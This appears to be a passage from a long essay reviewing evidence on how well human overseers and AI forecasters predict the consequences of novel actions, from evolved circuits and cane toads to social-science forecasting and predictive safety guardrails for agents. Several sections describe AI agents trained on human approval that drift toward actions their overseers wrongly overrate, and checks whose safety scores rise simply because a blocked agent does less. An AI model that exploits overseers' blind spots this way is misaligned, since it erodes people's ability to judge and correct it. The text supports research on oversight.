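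Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, used a real chip instead of a simulator for *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996). Software can rewire the cells of this kind of chip, and a program modelled on natural selection designed a circuit in a 100-cell corner of it. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. A clock would have made this easy, but the circuit had none, and it had no outside components. Each cell reacts in a few nanoseconds, roughly 100,000 times faster than the tones the circuit had to time, and many people thought the task could not be done.

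The program started with 50 random configurations. It loaded each onto the real chip, played it ten half-second bursts of tone and scored how differently the circuit responded to the two frequencies. Higher-scoring configurations had more offspring, with occasional random changes. After 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks, the output switched cleanly between 0 and 5 volts whenever the tone changed.

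Thompson then froze cells, singly and together, and watched for errors to find out which ones mattered. Only 32 of the 100 did. According to the circuit diagram, some of these had no connection through which they could affect the output. When he froze one whose output was not connected to anything, the circuit stopped working properly. He suspected that such cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic effects.

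If an agent had proposed deleting the disconnected cells to save space, an engineer reviewing the diagram would have seen no reason to refuse. The diagram leaves out effects like these, and her expertise would have made the mistake more likely, because engineers design digital circuits so that such effects don't matter.

The circuit's perfect score on the bench also did not guarantee that it would work under other conditions. The chip had stayed within about 5 degrees of 31 °C while the circuit evolved. Thompson warmed it to 43 °C with a light bulb, then cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows, and the circuit made occasional errors at both temperatures. When he moved the circuit to another region of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another member of the final population did almost perfectly there, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance.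 The 1996 paper does not report trying the circuit on a second chip, though people often say it failed on other chips when they retell the story. Thompson expected that it might, and proposed evolving circuits on about ten chips at once to prevent this.

His earlier attempts had failed because they scored only whether the output was above or below a threshold, which gave no credit for small improvements. Before he calibrated the scoring, small measurement effects also favoured useless circuits that just connected the input to the output. As with the detectors, someone had to notice that high-scoring designs were not necessarily good.

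Nobody had to approve any of the configurations in advance, because none of them could damage the chip. The program ran about 250,000 trials, 50 in each of 5,000 generations, while Thompson worked on another project. He only had to predict correctly that the trials as a whole would be safe, and he could do that from knowing how the chip was built.

### Half of the best candidates failed

Effects on living things are harder to test, and it is harder to guarantee that a failure will be harmless. In 2020, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that a neural network had helped them find an antibiotic, which they named halicin. They had measured how well about 2,300 molecules stopped the bacterium *E. coli* from growing, trained the network on the results, and used it to rank about 6,000 molecules from a library of existing and experimental drugs.

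Other scientists had studied halicin as a treatment for diabetes, and its structure was unlike that of ordinary antibiotics, so a chemist looking for molecules similar to known antibiotics would probably have passed over it. In laboratory dishes it killed many bacteria that resist existing drugs, but it did not work against *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, which causes serious lung infections. It also cleared infections in mice. Neither result shows that it would be safe and effective in people.

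The researchers tested the 99 molecules that the network ranked highest for their effect on *E. coli*. Of these, 51 stopped the bacteria from growing and 48 did not. The network was still useful, since only 2 of 63 molecules from the bottom of the ranking worked. But a forecast that is wrong about half the time is useful only where errors do little harm, as in a dish, where a wrong guess wastes a little time and material. If doctors had given all 99 molecules to patients on the network's recommendation, some patients would have received one of the 48 that did not stop the bacteria even in a dish.

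Drug developers therefore test in stages, first in lab dishes, then in animals, then in a few volunteers, and then in larger trials. Each stage costs more than the last, and after each one overseers must decide whether the next is safe enough to begin. They still have to predict what will happen, but each prediction covers a smaller step and draws on evidence from the stage before.

### Which cases people hear about

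Halicin would not be well known if it had been among the 48. The detector researchers likewise started from thousands of random layouts and published the 50 that beat Voyager. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), OpenAI ran its system on six famous unsolved problems at once and announced a solution to one. "We didn't expect it to solve any," said OpenAI researcher Noam Brown. The success is impressive, but someone who heard only about Navier–Stokes would have a poor idea of how often such unlikely attempts succeed.

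As with Move 37, this selection makes strange proposals look better than they are. Experts can also look better than they are, because when they reject a strange proposal and nobody tests it, no one finds out whether it would have worked. Wrongly rejected proposals would show how much is lost when a method like MONA trains an agent on human approval, but they leave almost no record. To count them, researchers would have to collect experts' ratings of every proposal first, then test the ones the experts disliked as well as the ones they liked, as some have done with research ideas.

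### When the first trial is the real thing

Thompson could try a circuit before relying on it because the trial took place in a closed setting, where a failure could not spread. An overseer who approves such a trial must predict that it is harmless and that the setting resembles the real one closely enough for the result to be informative. For other actions, the first informative trial is the action itself, so the overseer must predict all of its consequences in advance.

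For many proposals, tests before launch can reveal only some of the consequences. A payments manager reviewing an AI's new code could replay last month's declined charges through a copy of the system to check whether the code ever charges a customer twice. The replay would not show how the banks will respond, because the copy doesn't include them. She could send one live charge in a hundred through the new route, but if the banks' fraud filters react only to large bursts, the small trial would pass and the full launch would still fail.

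Australia released cane toads in 1935 without an informative trial of their most important effects. Beetles were damaging sugar cane in Queensland, and growers in Puerto Rico had credited the toads with controlling a similar pest. Government sugar scientists imported about 100 toads from Hawaii, bred them, and released some 2,400 of their young. The toads did little to the beetles, which spend much of their adult lives up in the cane where toads cannot reach them. But they multiplied and spread across northern Australia, poisoning native predators that tried to eat them, and nobody has found a way to remove the toads.

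An experiment in an enclosure could have shown that toads are bad at catching cane beetles, and this alone might have stopped the release. But it could not have shown how far the toads would spread over the following decades, or what would happen to the animals they met. The people in charge could only forecast that. At least one expert forecast it well. Walter Froggatt, a retired government entomologist, warned that the toad might become as great a pest as the rabbit, and the authorities suspended further releases for a time before letting them resume. Even with a correct forecast available, somebody still had to recognise it as the better one.

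Australia had done much better with a moth a decade earlier. Prickly pear, a cactus from the Americas, had taken over huge areas of farmland, and scientists proposed importing an Argentine moth whose caterpillars eat it. Before releasing the moth in 1926, they shut caterpillars in with crops and other useful plants to see whether hunger would make them switch. The caterpillars died instead, and within about seven years of the release the moth had destroyed most of the cactus. The test could not predict how well the moth would spread, but it checked for the most obvious risk.

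The result was reassuring partly because Australia has no native cacti. In 1957, people released the same moth on the Caribbean island of Nevis, again to control prickly pear. By 1989 it had reached Florida, where it attacks native cacti, including some rare ones.

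## How well people forecast the effects of untried interventions

Walter Froggatt was right about the cane toad and the sugar scientists were wrong, but we can't infer from one release how often experts foresee an intervention's effects. To find out, researchers have to collect many people's predictions before an intervention begins, measure its effects, and check whether the predictions beat a simple rule, such as assuming that nothing will change. Social scientists now do this fairly often. In *Predicting Social Science Results*, Evans, Imai and Toussaert (2025) gathered 104 papers from the past decade in which people forecast a study's results. The papers cover more than 3,000 outcomes and 41,000 forecasters.

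These studies measure different skills. Suppose a payments manager has three proposals for retrying declined charges. She has to rank them to choose one, and estimate the size of its effect to decide whether it is worth two months of engineering. She also has to foresee side effects that nobody asked her about, such as banks tightening their fraud filters. A person can have one of these skills without the others. If the proposals would raise collections by 1%, 2% and 3%, and she predicts 10%, 20% and 30%, she has ranked them perfectly but overestimated every effect tenfold.

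### Research ideas before and after the experiments

The study most similar to approving actions in advance concerns proposals for AI research. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested 43 ideas for new ways of prompting language models, 19 written by researchers and 24 by an AI agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Expert reviewers had scored all the written proposals in an earlier study. Si and colleagues then randomly assigned each idea to a researcher in that area, who had three months to carry it out and spent 103 hours on average. A panel of 58 experts reviewed the resulting papers and code without knowing where the ideas had come from.

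Because the assignment ignored the earlier scores, the team also learned what became of ideas that reviewers had disliked.

One of the scores was for effectiveness compared with existing methods, from 1 to 10. Reviewers had to guess this score before the experiments, but could base it on the results afterwards. A score of 5 meant mixed results and 6 meant noticeable improvements.

| | Average score before | Average score after | Correlation between the two |
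|---|---|---|---|
| Human ideas (19) | 4.83 | 4.78 | 0.02 |
| AI ideas (24) | 6.00 | 4.13 | 0.17 |

The reviewers rated the human ideas correctly on average but overrated the AI ideas by almost two points. Giving every AI idea a 5 would have come closer to the average outcome. The reviewers expected the AI ideas to work better than the human ones. The AI ideas ended up scoring lower, but there were so few projects that this difference could be due to chance.

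The correlations measure how well reviewers could tell good ideas from bad ones within each group, on a scale where 0 means no foresight and 1 means perfect foresight. A correlation of 0.17 means the early scores account for about 3% of the variation in how well the AI ideas worked. For excitement, the correlation among AI ideas was −0.32, so the ideas that reviewers found more exciting tended to do worse.

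These numbers are rough. With 24 ideas, a measured correlation of 0.17 is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.25 to 0.54. The later scores are also opinions, and reviewers often disagree about the same paper, which would lower the correlation even if the early reviewers predicted very well. The drop in the AI ideas' scores is much firmer evidence because it appeared on all four measures reviewers used both times.

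Some of that drop came from changes to the plans. Six AI ideas included human evaluation of the results, which the researchers who carried them out replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. One reviewer had singled out a planned study with native speakers as a possible major contribution, but it never took place. Even when Si and colleagues left these six ideas out, the AI ideas still fell significantly further than the human ones.

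The reviewers had rated the AI ideas as more novel, and may have overrated them because people overrate unfamiliar proposals. Another possible reason is that a language model writes proposals that sound better than they are, whether or not they are novel. The comparison cannot separate these explanations, but either problem could lead overseers of AI agents to overrate the actions they are asked to approve.

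David Lindner is hopeful about MONA partly because he has recognised great research proposals that he would not have come up with himself. Si and colleagues' results suggest that this recognition is less reliable than it feels. One of the early reviewers wrote of an AI idea that "this is pretty hard to predict" and that everything depended on how the experiments turned out.

### Choosing among options

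The skill an overseer needs under MONA is ranking actions, because training favours whichever action she rates highest. Forecasters have ranked interventions well in some experiments and very badly in others.

One of the better forecasting records comes from an experiment in which people online pressed the A and B keys as fast as they could. DellaVigna and Pope (2018), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, tested 15 ways of motivating them, some using different rates of pay and others using psychological techniques. According to Pope, in *Devin G. Pope Says Expert Advice Isn’t Always Better*, the forecasters were 208 academics who study decision-making and several hundred students and other non-experts. The academics' average forecast was close to the actual results and more accurate than 96% of individual forecasts.

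The academics predicted the number of key presses better than the non-experts. But when DellaVigna and Pope scored forecasters only on ranking the 15 treatments, the academics had no advantage. Seniority, citations and field made no difference to accuracy. The forecasters also had close precedents, because they had first seen how hard people worked under three reference pay schemes.

Forecasters did much worse with programmes to get people to the gym. In *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science*, Milkman and colleagues (2021) tested 54 four-week programmes at once on about 61,000 gym members. About 45% of the programmes increased weekly visits, by between 9% and 27%, and 8% had a measurable effect after they ended. The best one offered tiny rewards for coming back after a missed workout. Impartial judges failed to predict which programmes would work best. The researchers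 consulted more than 300 experts, according to Ventura Breeze's *Physical activity*.

That failure is only limited evidence that people forecast badly. Andrew Gelman, in *Social experiments and the often-neglected role of theory* (2023), notes that evidence about the separate programmes was mixed because effects can be hard to detect even in a study of this size. Each programme had only about 1,100 participants. If most of the programmes were about equally good, their measured order was largely luck and nobody could have predicted it. An overseer choosing among nearly equal options also loses little by choosing wrongly.

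Political campaigns pay consultants to predict which messages will persuade voters. In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) measured how far various messages changed people's opinions and asked practitioners and members of the public to predict the effects. Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024) reports that the study covered 172 messages about 21 issues, and that the practitioners worked for campaigns, polling firms and advocacy organisations. The practitioners did no better than the public, and both groups did barely better than chance. Experience may teach consultants very little about persuasion, because they can work on campaigns for decades without finding out which of their messages persuaded anyone.

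Evans and colleagues tested how well forecasters rank policies across many studies. They took pairs of policies that researchers had tested on the same outcome and checked how often forecasters favoured the better one. They combined the forecasts in six ways, such as taking the average, the most pessimistic forecast, or the share of people who preferred each policy, and only some of these methods did better than chance.

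They also give an example in which economists got a number exactly right but misunderstood what was going on. Researchers had handed in "lost" wallets containing different amounts of money and counted how many were returned to their owners.

| | No money | $13 | $94 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists' prediction | 69% | 69% | 66% |
| Actual return rate | 39% | 57% | 66% |

People returned more wallets when there was more money inside, whereas the economists had expected a large sum to tempt a few people into keeping the wallet. If the researchers had tested only the $94 wallet, the economists' forecast would have looked accurate. An overseer who predicts one result correctly may likewise be wrong about why it happened, and would then mispredict the effects of the next action that depends on the same mechanism.

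### The trouble with beating "no effect"

People tend to overestimate the effects of interventions. Bowen (2022), in *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, analysed five studies in which 640 professional behavioural scientists predicted experimental results. Their predictions were consistently no better than those of simple rules such as "behavioral interventions have no effect", and were often worse.

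The largest collection of forecasts is somewhat more encouraging. It comes from the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers post studies and invite people to predict the results. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed the platform's first 100 projects, which drew 53,298 forecasts, and had results for 66 of those projects. Forecasters overestimated the effects on average, as Bowen also found, but the average forecast was quite a good predictor of the actual effect.

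Both findings can be true at once. Imagine three interventions, with forecasts that are all four times too large.

| Intervention | Actual effect | Forecast | Error of the forecast | Error of "no effect" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 12 | 9 | 3 |

The forecasts have an average error of 6, compared with 2 for predicting that no intervention has any effect. But they rank the interventions correctly, and anyone who knew they were four times too large could divide them by four and get every effect right. DellaVigna and Vivalt recommend a milder version of this correction, in which researchers shrink the forecasts and give more weight to forecasters with good records.

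It is hard for an overseer to know how much to shrink a forecast. The manager could look up how far her team's past forecasts overshot and cut the new one by the same proportion, but this works only if the new proposal is like the old ones. Always forecasting "no effect" is a poor rule for approval, however accurate it is on average, because if she relied on it she would never approve anything or foresee harm. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, also found that forecasts by language models substantially outperformed a forecast of no effect.

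Forecasters' confidence is not a reliable guide to their accuracy either. In the key-pressing study, confidence modestly predicted accuracy, but on the much larger platform, more confident forecasters were less accurate. The Social Science Prediction Platform calls high confidence a warning sign.

Even contrary evidence may not lower expectations. In *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial*, 280 academics and research staff predicted a trial's effect, with small payments for the most accurate. The researchers told a random subset of them that a pilot had found no effect. The forecasts were far too optimistic and hardly responded to this news, and self-described experts in the area resisted it most. Similarly, a manager who lets an AI agent reroute one charge in a hundred before deciding on the rest gains nothing from this test if she explains away a disappointing month.

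### Product ideas at Microsoft

Software companies learn the effects of their decisions faster than most organisations because they can show a new feature to a random half of their users and compare the two halves within weeks. *Online Experimentation at Microsoft*, by Kohavi, Crook and colleagues, describes how the company built a system for running such tests, which show whether a feature changed customers' behaviour.

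About a third of the feature ideas that Microsoft tested improved the measure they were meant to improve, a third made no detectable difference and a third made it worse. Someone who predicted that every idea would fail would have been right about two-thirds of the time. Microsoft's *Large Scale Experimentation at Bing* (2013) puts the success rate at less than a third for the company as a whole and lower still for Bing, its search engine, which engineers had already optimised heavily. Big Think's *Trust Data, Not Instinct* describes a contest in which Ronny Kohavi, who led this work, offered a shirt for correctly guessing the outcomes of experiments and never had to give one away.

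These figures are valuable because they come from real decisions, but they are not quite forecasts, since nobody recorded how likely each team thought its idea was to succeed. A sensible team might test an idea it gives a one in three chance, because testing costs little and a success could be worth millions. The figures do show that if managers approved every idea that had survived internal review, they would ship about as many harmful changes as helpful ones.

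Bing's low rate matters for AI agents too. An agent that maintains a payment system will usually be changing something people have tuned for years, so the obvious improvements have already been made. Most of the remaining proposals will probably do nothing or do harm, however well the agent reasons about them.

### Effects that arrive years later

Most research on forecasting skill tests predictions of what the world will look like, such as who will win an election. Manifund's *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects*, a funding proposal by the economist David Rhys Bernard, contrasts these "state" forecasts with "impact" forecasts, which predict the difference an action makes. Overseers deciding whether to approve an AI's action need impact forecasts. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records on questions about world events, have not necessarily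 shown that they are good at making them.

In Bernard's study, 511 participants, including experienced forecasters, academics and laypeople, made 25,980 forecasts of the short-run and long-run effects in seven randomised trials that had followed people for at least five years. The experienced forecasters and the academics were both more accurate than the laypeople. On the main measure, the forecasters also beat the academics, partly because they judged their own uncertainty better. Bernard notes on Manifund that the forecasters' advantage over the academics depended on how he scored accuracy.

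However, neither group consistently beat simple benchmarks. Bernard also gave randomly chosen participants extra details about the programme, information about the place where it ran, or advice on how to forecast well, but found no evidence that any of this helped. This suggests that giving overseers longer briefings may not improve their forecasts.

People who know a place well can be especially optimistic about what will work there. Kate Casey and colleagues revisited a community development programme in Sierra Leone more than a decade after it began. According to the health economist Nicholas Otis, they collected forecasts of its long-run effects from academics, policymakers and students, both in Sierra Leone and in richer countries. The local policymakers' forecasts were too optimistic.

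Environmental impact assessment is the oldest large system of advance approval based on forecasts. A company that wants to dig a mine predicts the effects on water, air and wildlife, and an official decides whether to approve it partly on the basis of those predictions. Buckley (1991), in *Auditing the precision and accuracy of environmental impact predictions in Australia*, compared such predictions with later monitoring results. Average accuracy was 44%, where 100% means the impact was as predicted. Accuracy was 53% when the impact was no worse than predicted but only 33% when it was worse, which is when an official would most have needed an accurate forecast.

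The companies that made these predictions wanted approval, and an AI agent trained on approval would have a similar incentive. That might explain some of the error, but the audit compares predictions only with actual impacts, so it can't show whether the companies believed what they predicted. Governments have approved projects on the basis of impact assessments for half a century and have seldom checked the predictions afterwards. *Dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment*, from EIANZ, the professional body for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand, reports that only a handful of studies have tried to verify them.

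### Side effects that nobody asked about

In nearly all of these studies, the researchers told the forecasters which outcome to predict. The judges of the gym programmes were asked to predict gym visits, but not whether a programme would cause injuries or lead people to give up another sport. Audits of environmental predictions have a similar limit. They start from written predictions, so they can show that a forecast of dust was too low but will tend to miss effects that nobody wrote down.

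An overseer gets no such list. The manager reviewing instant retries might rank the three proposals correctly and estimate the gain in collections to within a dollar, and still approve something harmful because she did not think of the banks. Naming side effects is therefore probably the skill an overseer most needs when reviewing a novel action. Ranking and estimating size help only with effects she has already thought of, and she lacks the precedents from which she would normally learn what else to check.

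The closest thing to a measurement comes from Si and colleagues, who sorted reviewers' written comments by subject and compared those made before the experiments with those made after. Before the experiments, reviewers mostly discussed whether an idea was original and important, and often assumed it would work. Reviewers who read the results also noticed missing comparisons, heavy use of computing power and methods that would not work elsewhere, which the earlier reviewers had almost entirely overlooked.

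Reviewers could have spotted at least one of these problems from the written plan. A reviewer of a finished project complained that the method was "very computationally expensive", which someone could have estimated from a description of its steps. This resembles Wentworth's worry that people do not know which questions to ask. But these were weaknesses of research plans, not harm to outsiders, and the two sets of reviewers saw different material, so the comparison can't be used to estimate how often reviewers miss problems.

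Researchers could test this skill directly by showing people a planned intervention and asking them to list everything it might change, with a probability for each change. After the intervention, a separate team that hadn't seen the lists would look for changes as widely as it could. The score would have to count both missed important effects and false alarms, because otherwise people could score well by listing every harm they could think of. The search would be the most expensive part, but a narrower one would miss side effects. For example, a trial that measures only gym visits can't detect injuries.

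### From forecasters to overseers

Most of the interventions in these studies try to change people's behavior by paying, persuading or teaching them. People's reactions are hard to predict, for the reasons Lucas gave. Predicting what a command will do to a file is much easier, so these accuracy figures are a poor guide to how well an engineer would do it. They are more relevant to actions like rerouting payments, whose effects depend on how banks and customers react.

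The forecasters also worked quickly. The platform advertises most of its surveys as taking 5 to 20 minutes, while an overseer in training could spend days on a rating and might do much better. Bernard's finding that extra information did not help is a reason for doubt, but reading a fuller briefing differs from running calculations or questioning the people involved.

These comparisons show that people often predict poorly and that experience in a field often doesn't help. But none of them separates interventions the forecaster found familiar from ones she found strange, so an overseer deciding when to distrust her own predictions can't learn from them how much worse people predict as novelty increases.

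Even poor foresight has some value if its errors are random. Suppose an overseer picks the highest-rated of 100 proposals, and both the ratings and the proposals' true quality follow bell curves. If r is the correlation between them, the proposal she picks will on average be

r × 2.5 standard deviations

better than a typical one. With r = 0.17, as for effectiveness among the AI research ideas, that is 0.43 standard deviations, which would put her choice ahead of roughly two thirds of the others. She will be disappointed, because its rating was 2.5 standard deviations above average, but she has done better than choosing blindly.

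The calculation assumes that her errors are random across proposals, which is reasonable when people devise interventions without thinking about who will forecast them. The assumption fails once training on her ratings draws an agent toward her mistakes, as a wide search did with Hugh's. Among that agent's proposals, the correlation could be zero or negative. Reviewers in Si and colleagues' study overrated the AI's ideas much more than the human ideas, even though nobody had trained the AI to please them. Overseers would probably overrate an agent's proposals even more if it had learned from thousands of their ratings.

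An overseer who approves actions every day gets feedback that most of these forecasters did not. DellaVigna and Vivalt found that a panel of motivated people who forecast repeatedly was more accurate than other forecasters, but repeat forecasters in general were not, so practice alone does not seem to be enough. They also found that people who were accurate about one study tended to be accurate about others, and that expertise in a study's field did not increase accuracy. A company could therefore choose overseers by testing them on past changes with known results, rather than by job title or how sure they sound.

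Averaging several overseers' predictions should also help, judging by the key-pressing study, and the platform's researchers found that even a small crowd is useful. But averaging would not remove a mistake that all the overseers share, such as a wrong belief about how banks detect fraud.

The feedback has gaps, because a manager never learns what the proposals she rejected would have done. A company could copy Si and colleagues on a small scale by picking a few harmless, reversible proposals at random from the rejected ones each month and trying them. It would also have to record more than the measure each change was supposed to improve. If the company logs collections but not complaints from banks, the manager will get better at predicting only collections.

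## Experiments on helping overseers foresee consequences

Researchers have tested several kinds of aid for overseers who forecast poorly: a second AI system that predicts what a proposal will do, a simulator that shows the result before the agent acts, advisers who argue for and against the proposal, and a panel that votes on it. Most of the tests measure how accurate the aid is, and only a few measure whether people judge better with it.

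### Predicting which research idea will work

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave a model descriptions of two AI research ideas, such as two ways of getting past a chatbot's safety training, and asked which would do better on a set of standard tests. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs with known results and added a program that searches older papers for relevant findings. On 1,585 new pairs, the system chose the better idea 77% of the time.

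For 45 of these pairs, the team also recruited 25 researchers who knew the topics. Five of them judged each pair, spending about nine minutes on it. The majority view was right for 48.9% of the pairs, while the trained system was right for 64.4%. The gap is large but amounts to only seven pairs. The best researcher on each topic averaged 60.0%, but this figure is inflated because the team chose these researchers by their scores on the same pairs.

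A model that has already read the results can appear to predict them. Every test pair therefore included an idea published after GPT-4.1's training data ended, and the search program could see only earlier papers. For a stricter check, Wen and colleagues used 33 pairs based on unpublished projects from Si and colleagues' research on human and AI ideas. The system got 21 of the 33 right (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve, so this is encouraging but weak evidence.

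The system may also be biased toward ideas that sound new. Its accuracy was 81.6% when the winning idea emphasized novel concepts more than the losing one, and 61.2% when it did not. The system passed a similar test that compared entirely new methods with small changes to old ones, so the bias may be limited. But if the bias exists, the system is least reliable on proposals that sound original but fail, which an overseer particularly needs to catch.

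The accurate version of the system also gives no reasons. When Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to write out its reasoning before choosing, it was only 48% accurate. An overseer who uses the accurate version learns that a plan will probably score well, but not how it will do so. Of Filan's three cases, this is the one in which the overseer approves a bad plan.

Models had looked more impressive on an earlier test, BrainBench. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) reports that models beat experts at distinguishing real summaries of neuroscience studies from copies with altered findings. This task may require less foresight than it seems, because models trained on scientific text that ran backwards also did very well on it in *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024).

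### Knowing which forecasts to trust

Even an unreliable forecast is useful if the overseer can tell when to ignore it. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) asked models and experts to predict the results of 405 experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. It used papers that appeared after March 2025, to avoid overlap with the models' training data, and turned off web search. The models got between 14% and 26% right, and the experts about 20%.

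The experts were much better than the models at recognising which results were predictable. They were right about 5% of the time on questions they considered impossible to answer without running the experiment, and about 80% of the time on those they considered easiest to answer by reasoning. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% regardless of their stated confidence, but they did do better on the questions the experts rated as predictable. It might therefore be sensible for the overseer to decide whether an action's consequences are predictable before she asks a model to predict them.

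Models may estimate their own uncertainty better in other fields. Vivalt found that when models gave a range for the effect of an economic programme, the true effect fell inside it about as often as their stated confidence implied. The ranges also tended to be wider for effects that were harder to predict.

A newer comparison, *Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), gave AI agents up to eight hours, a powerful processor and web access to rank experiments by their results. One task was to order 13 versions of a chemical reaction by how much product they yield. A perfect ranking scores 1 and random rankings average 0. On 100 tasks from published papers, the best agent averaged 0.478. Letting OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reason for longer did not improve its score, although its runs took almost five times as long.

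The team hid the measured values, disguised the experiments and screened what the agents read for signs of the original papers. They also set 16 tasks from unpublished laboratory work. Twelve of the thirteen agent set-ups ranked these experiments better than chance, which is good evidence that the models can predict results they have never read. But unpublished results can still concern a familiar subject. One task was to rank ten solvents by how well they conduct electricity with a common battery salt dissolved in them, and chemists already know a lot about such mixtures.

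The agents' rankings correlated more strongly with one another (0.52 on average) than with the measurements (0.33). An overseer who asks a second model may therefore get the same mistake twice. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) reports a similar result for AI agents that forecast whether experiments they had proposed would succeed. Their forecasts beat a simple base rate, but a fresh copy of the same model that had not worked on the proposals was about as accurate, so working on the proposals apparently gave the agents no extra foresight that an overseer could use.

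### How large the effect will be

An overseer may also want to know whether a change is worth making. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, collected 288 ideas for changing machine-learning programs and had models predict how much each would change the program's score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted the direction of the change for 82% of the ideas the team analysed. Its R² was 0.49, so its predictions and the actual changes shared about half of their variation.

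For each unit of actual change, Opus 5.5 predicted 0.61 on average, so Bansal and colleagues conclude that it underestimates large effects. An overseer sees the prediction first, however, and wants to know what usually follows. Dividing R² by that slope gives the answer:

0.49 / 0.61 ≈ 0.80.

So a predicted gain of 10 points was followed by an actual gain of about 8. She should shrink the model's forecasts slightly, as DellaVigna and Vivalt recommend for human forecasts.

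The models did not favour their own ideas. A company could therefore ask the model behind an agent for a forecast without necessarily getting a flattering one, at least when the model has nothing to gain from approval. But in half the cases the team had asked for ideas that would worsen the score. An agent seeking approval would not propose those, so its proposals would probably be harder to tell apart. Accuracy also varied greatly between tasks, with GPT-6 Astra's R² at 0.81 on one and 0.02 on another, so a good record on one kind of change is weak evidence of accuracy on another.

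*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested forecasts of 1,173 experiments from AI research projects. Forecasters could see each project's earlier results. Assuming that each experiment would score the same as the last one gave an error of 0.608, and random variation sets a minimum error of about 0.211. The best models closed around half of that gap. But Jaffe and Sherburn also classified 540 of the models' final submissions and about 1,600 other experiments, and found no structural component that was new to the literature, so the forecasts were mostly about new combinations of familiar parts.

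Failures can be harder to predict than typical scores. *MLE-World* (2026) trains a model to predict what machine-learning programs will do when they run. It reports that statistics about a task are enough to predict many scores. Looking up a similar program rarely revealed why a new one would fail, because changing one line of code can cause a different error. An overseer could similarly struggle to predict how a payments change will fail, even if it is almost identical to one she has approved before.

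### Simulating an action before it runs

Researchers have built checks that predict the effect of each action by a computer-operating agent before the agent takes it. *SafePred* (2026) describes one such system and contrasts these checks with ordinary ones, which look only at the current screen and the proposed action. A world model makes the predictions, describing the next screen in words in some systems and generating a picture of it in others.

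Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of check in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*. Before an agent's proposed action runs, the check sends it to the world model with the task history and the safety rules. The world model outputs a judgment of whether the result would be risky, a list of any rules it would break and a short explanation. If the check accepts the action, the agent carries it out. Otherwise the agent reads the explanation and proposes another action, and the process repeats until an action passes or the allowed attempts run out. For example, the check might stop an agent from publishing a report that contains people's private details, and then let it publish a version without them.

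The table compares four agents without and with the check. The first two measures are scores out of 100 on computer tasks, and the last is the share of simulated household tasks that the agent was confirmed to have finished safely.

| Agent | Following safety rules | Completing tasks | Household tasks finished safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
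| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

On computer tasks, all four agents broke fewer rules with the check, but three completed less of their work, and the check made the models process about six times as much text. On household tasks, only Gemini became safer.

Foresight may not be the reason for the improvement. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the explanations sent to Qwen3.5-27B with irrelevant text, its safety score rose another 3.5 points, while its completion score fell 10.5 points. When they inverted the forecasts, safety reached 90.1 and completion fell to 13.7. An agent that keeps getting stopped does little and so breaks few rules, which is why the inverted forecasts would look best to a company that tracked only the safety score.

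The team also ran each proposed action in an isolated copy of the agent's environment, so the check used real effects instead of forecasts. Qwen3.5-27B's safety score was 84.7, almost the same as with ordinary forecasts. Knowing an action's exact effects was not enough, because some violations came from later actions.

The forecasts got worse further into the future. Several of the seven models the team tested missed many more risks beyond the first step, even when their overall accuracy barely changed. Accuracy can hide this because most actions are safe. If 5 of 100 actions are harmful, a model that calls everything safe is 95% accurate but misses all 5 harmful actions.

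Zhao and colleagues mainly sorted errors by how far ahead the risk lay, rather than by how unfamiliar or reversible the action was. The drop over longer horizons is still a bad sign for irreversible actions, because an action that looks safe now may do permanent damage several steps later. The tests don't measure how large the problem is for novel actions.

A forecast can also make an agent less careful. In one recorded case, an agent acted without further checks after the world model predicted no risk. A busy manager might similarly skip checks when a forecast shows no risk.

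By default, the same model proposed the actions and predicted their effects, so a fact it didn't know would be missing from both. Using other models as predictors for Qwen3.5-27B did not remove the trade-off between safety and completed work. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that an agent searching for actions with good predicted outcomes will tend to pick those the world model is too optimistic about. Arthur's search for actions that Hugh overrates has the same effect.

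Predictions of how people will react are almost untested. *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap* (2026) examined 113 works and found only two that directly scored forecasts of how people respond to an action assigned to the system. Neither used a language model. A simulator might correctly show the manager that a new script sends each declined charge to the second processor, but there is little evidence that it could predict how the banks would respond.

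### Two liars and an honest adviser

A small series of chess games, based on an idea from Eliezer Yudkowsky, tested whether an overseer can use advice when some of it is dishonest. *Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) describes the first game, in which a player called Alex had three human advisers and played against the chess program Komodo 12. One adviser wanted him to win and the other two were trying to make him lose, but he did not know which was which. The advisers could not use chess programs, so they had to rely on reasons they understood themselves.

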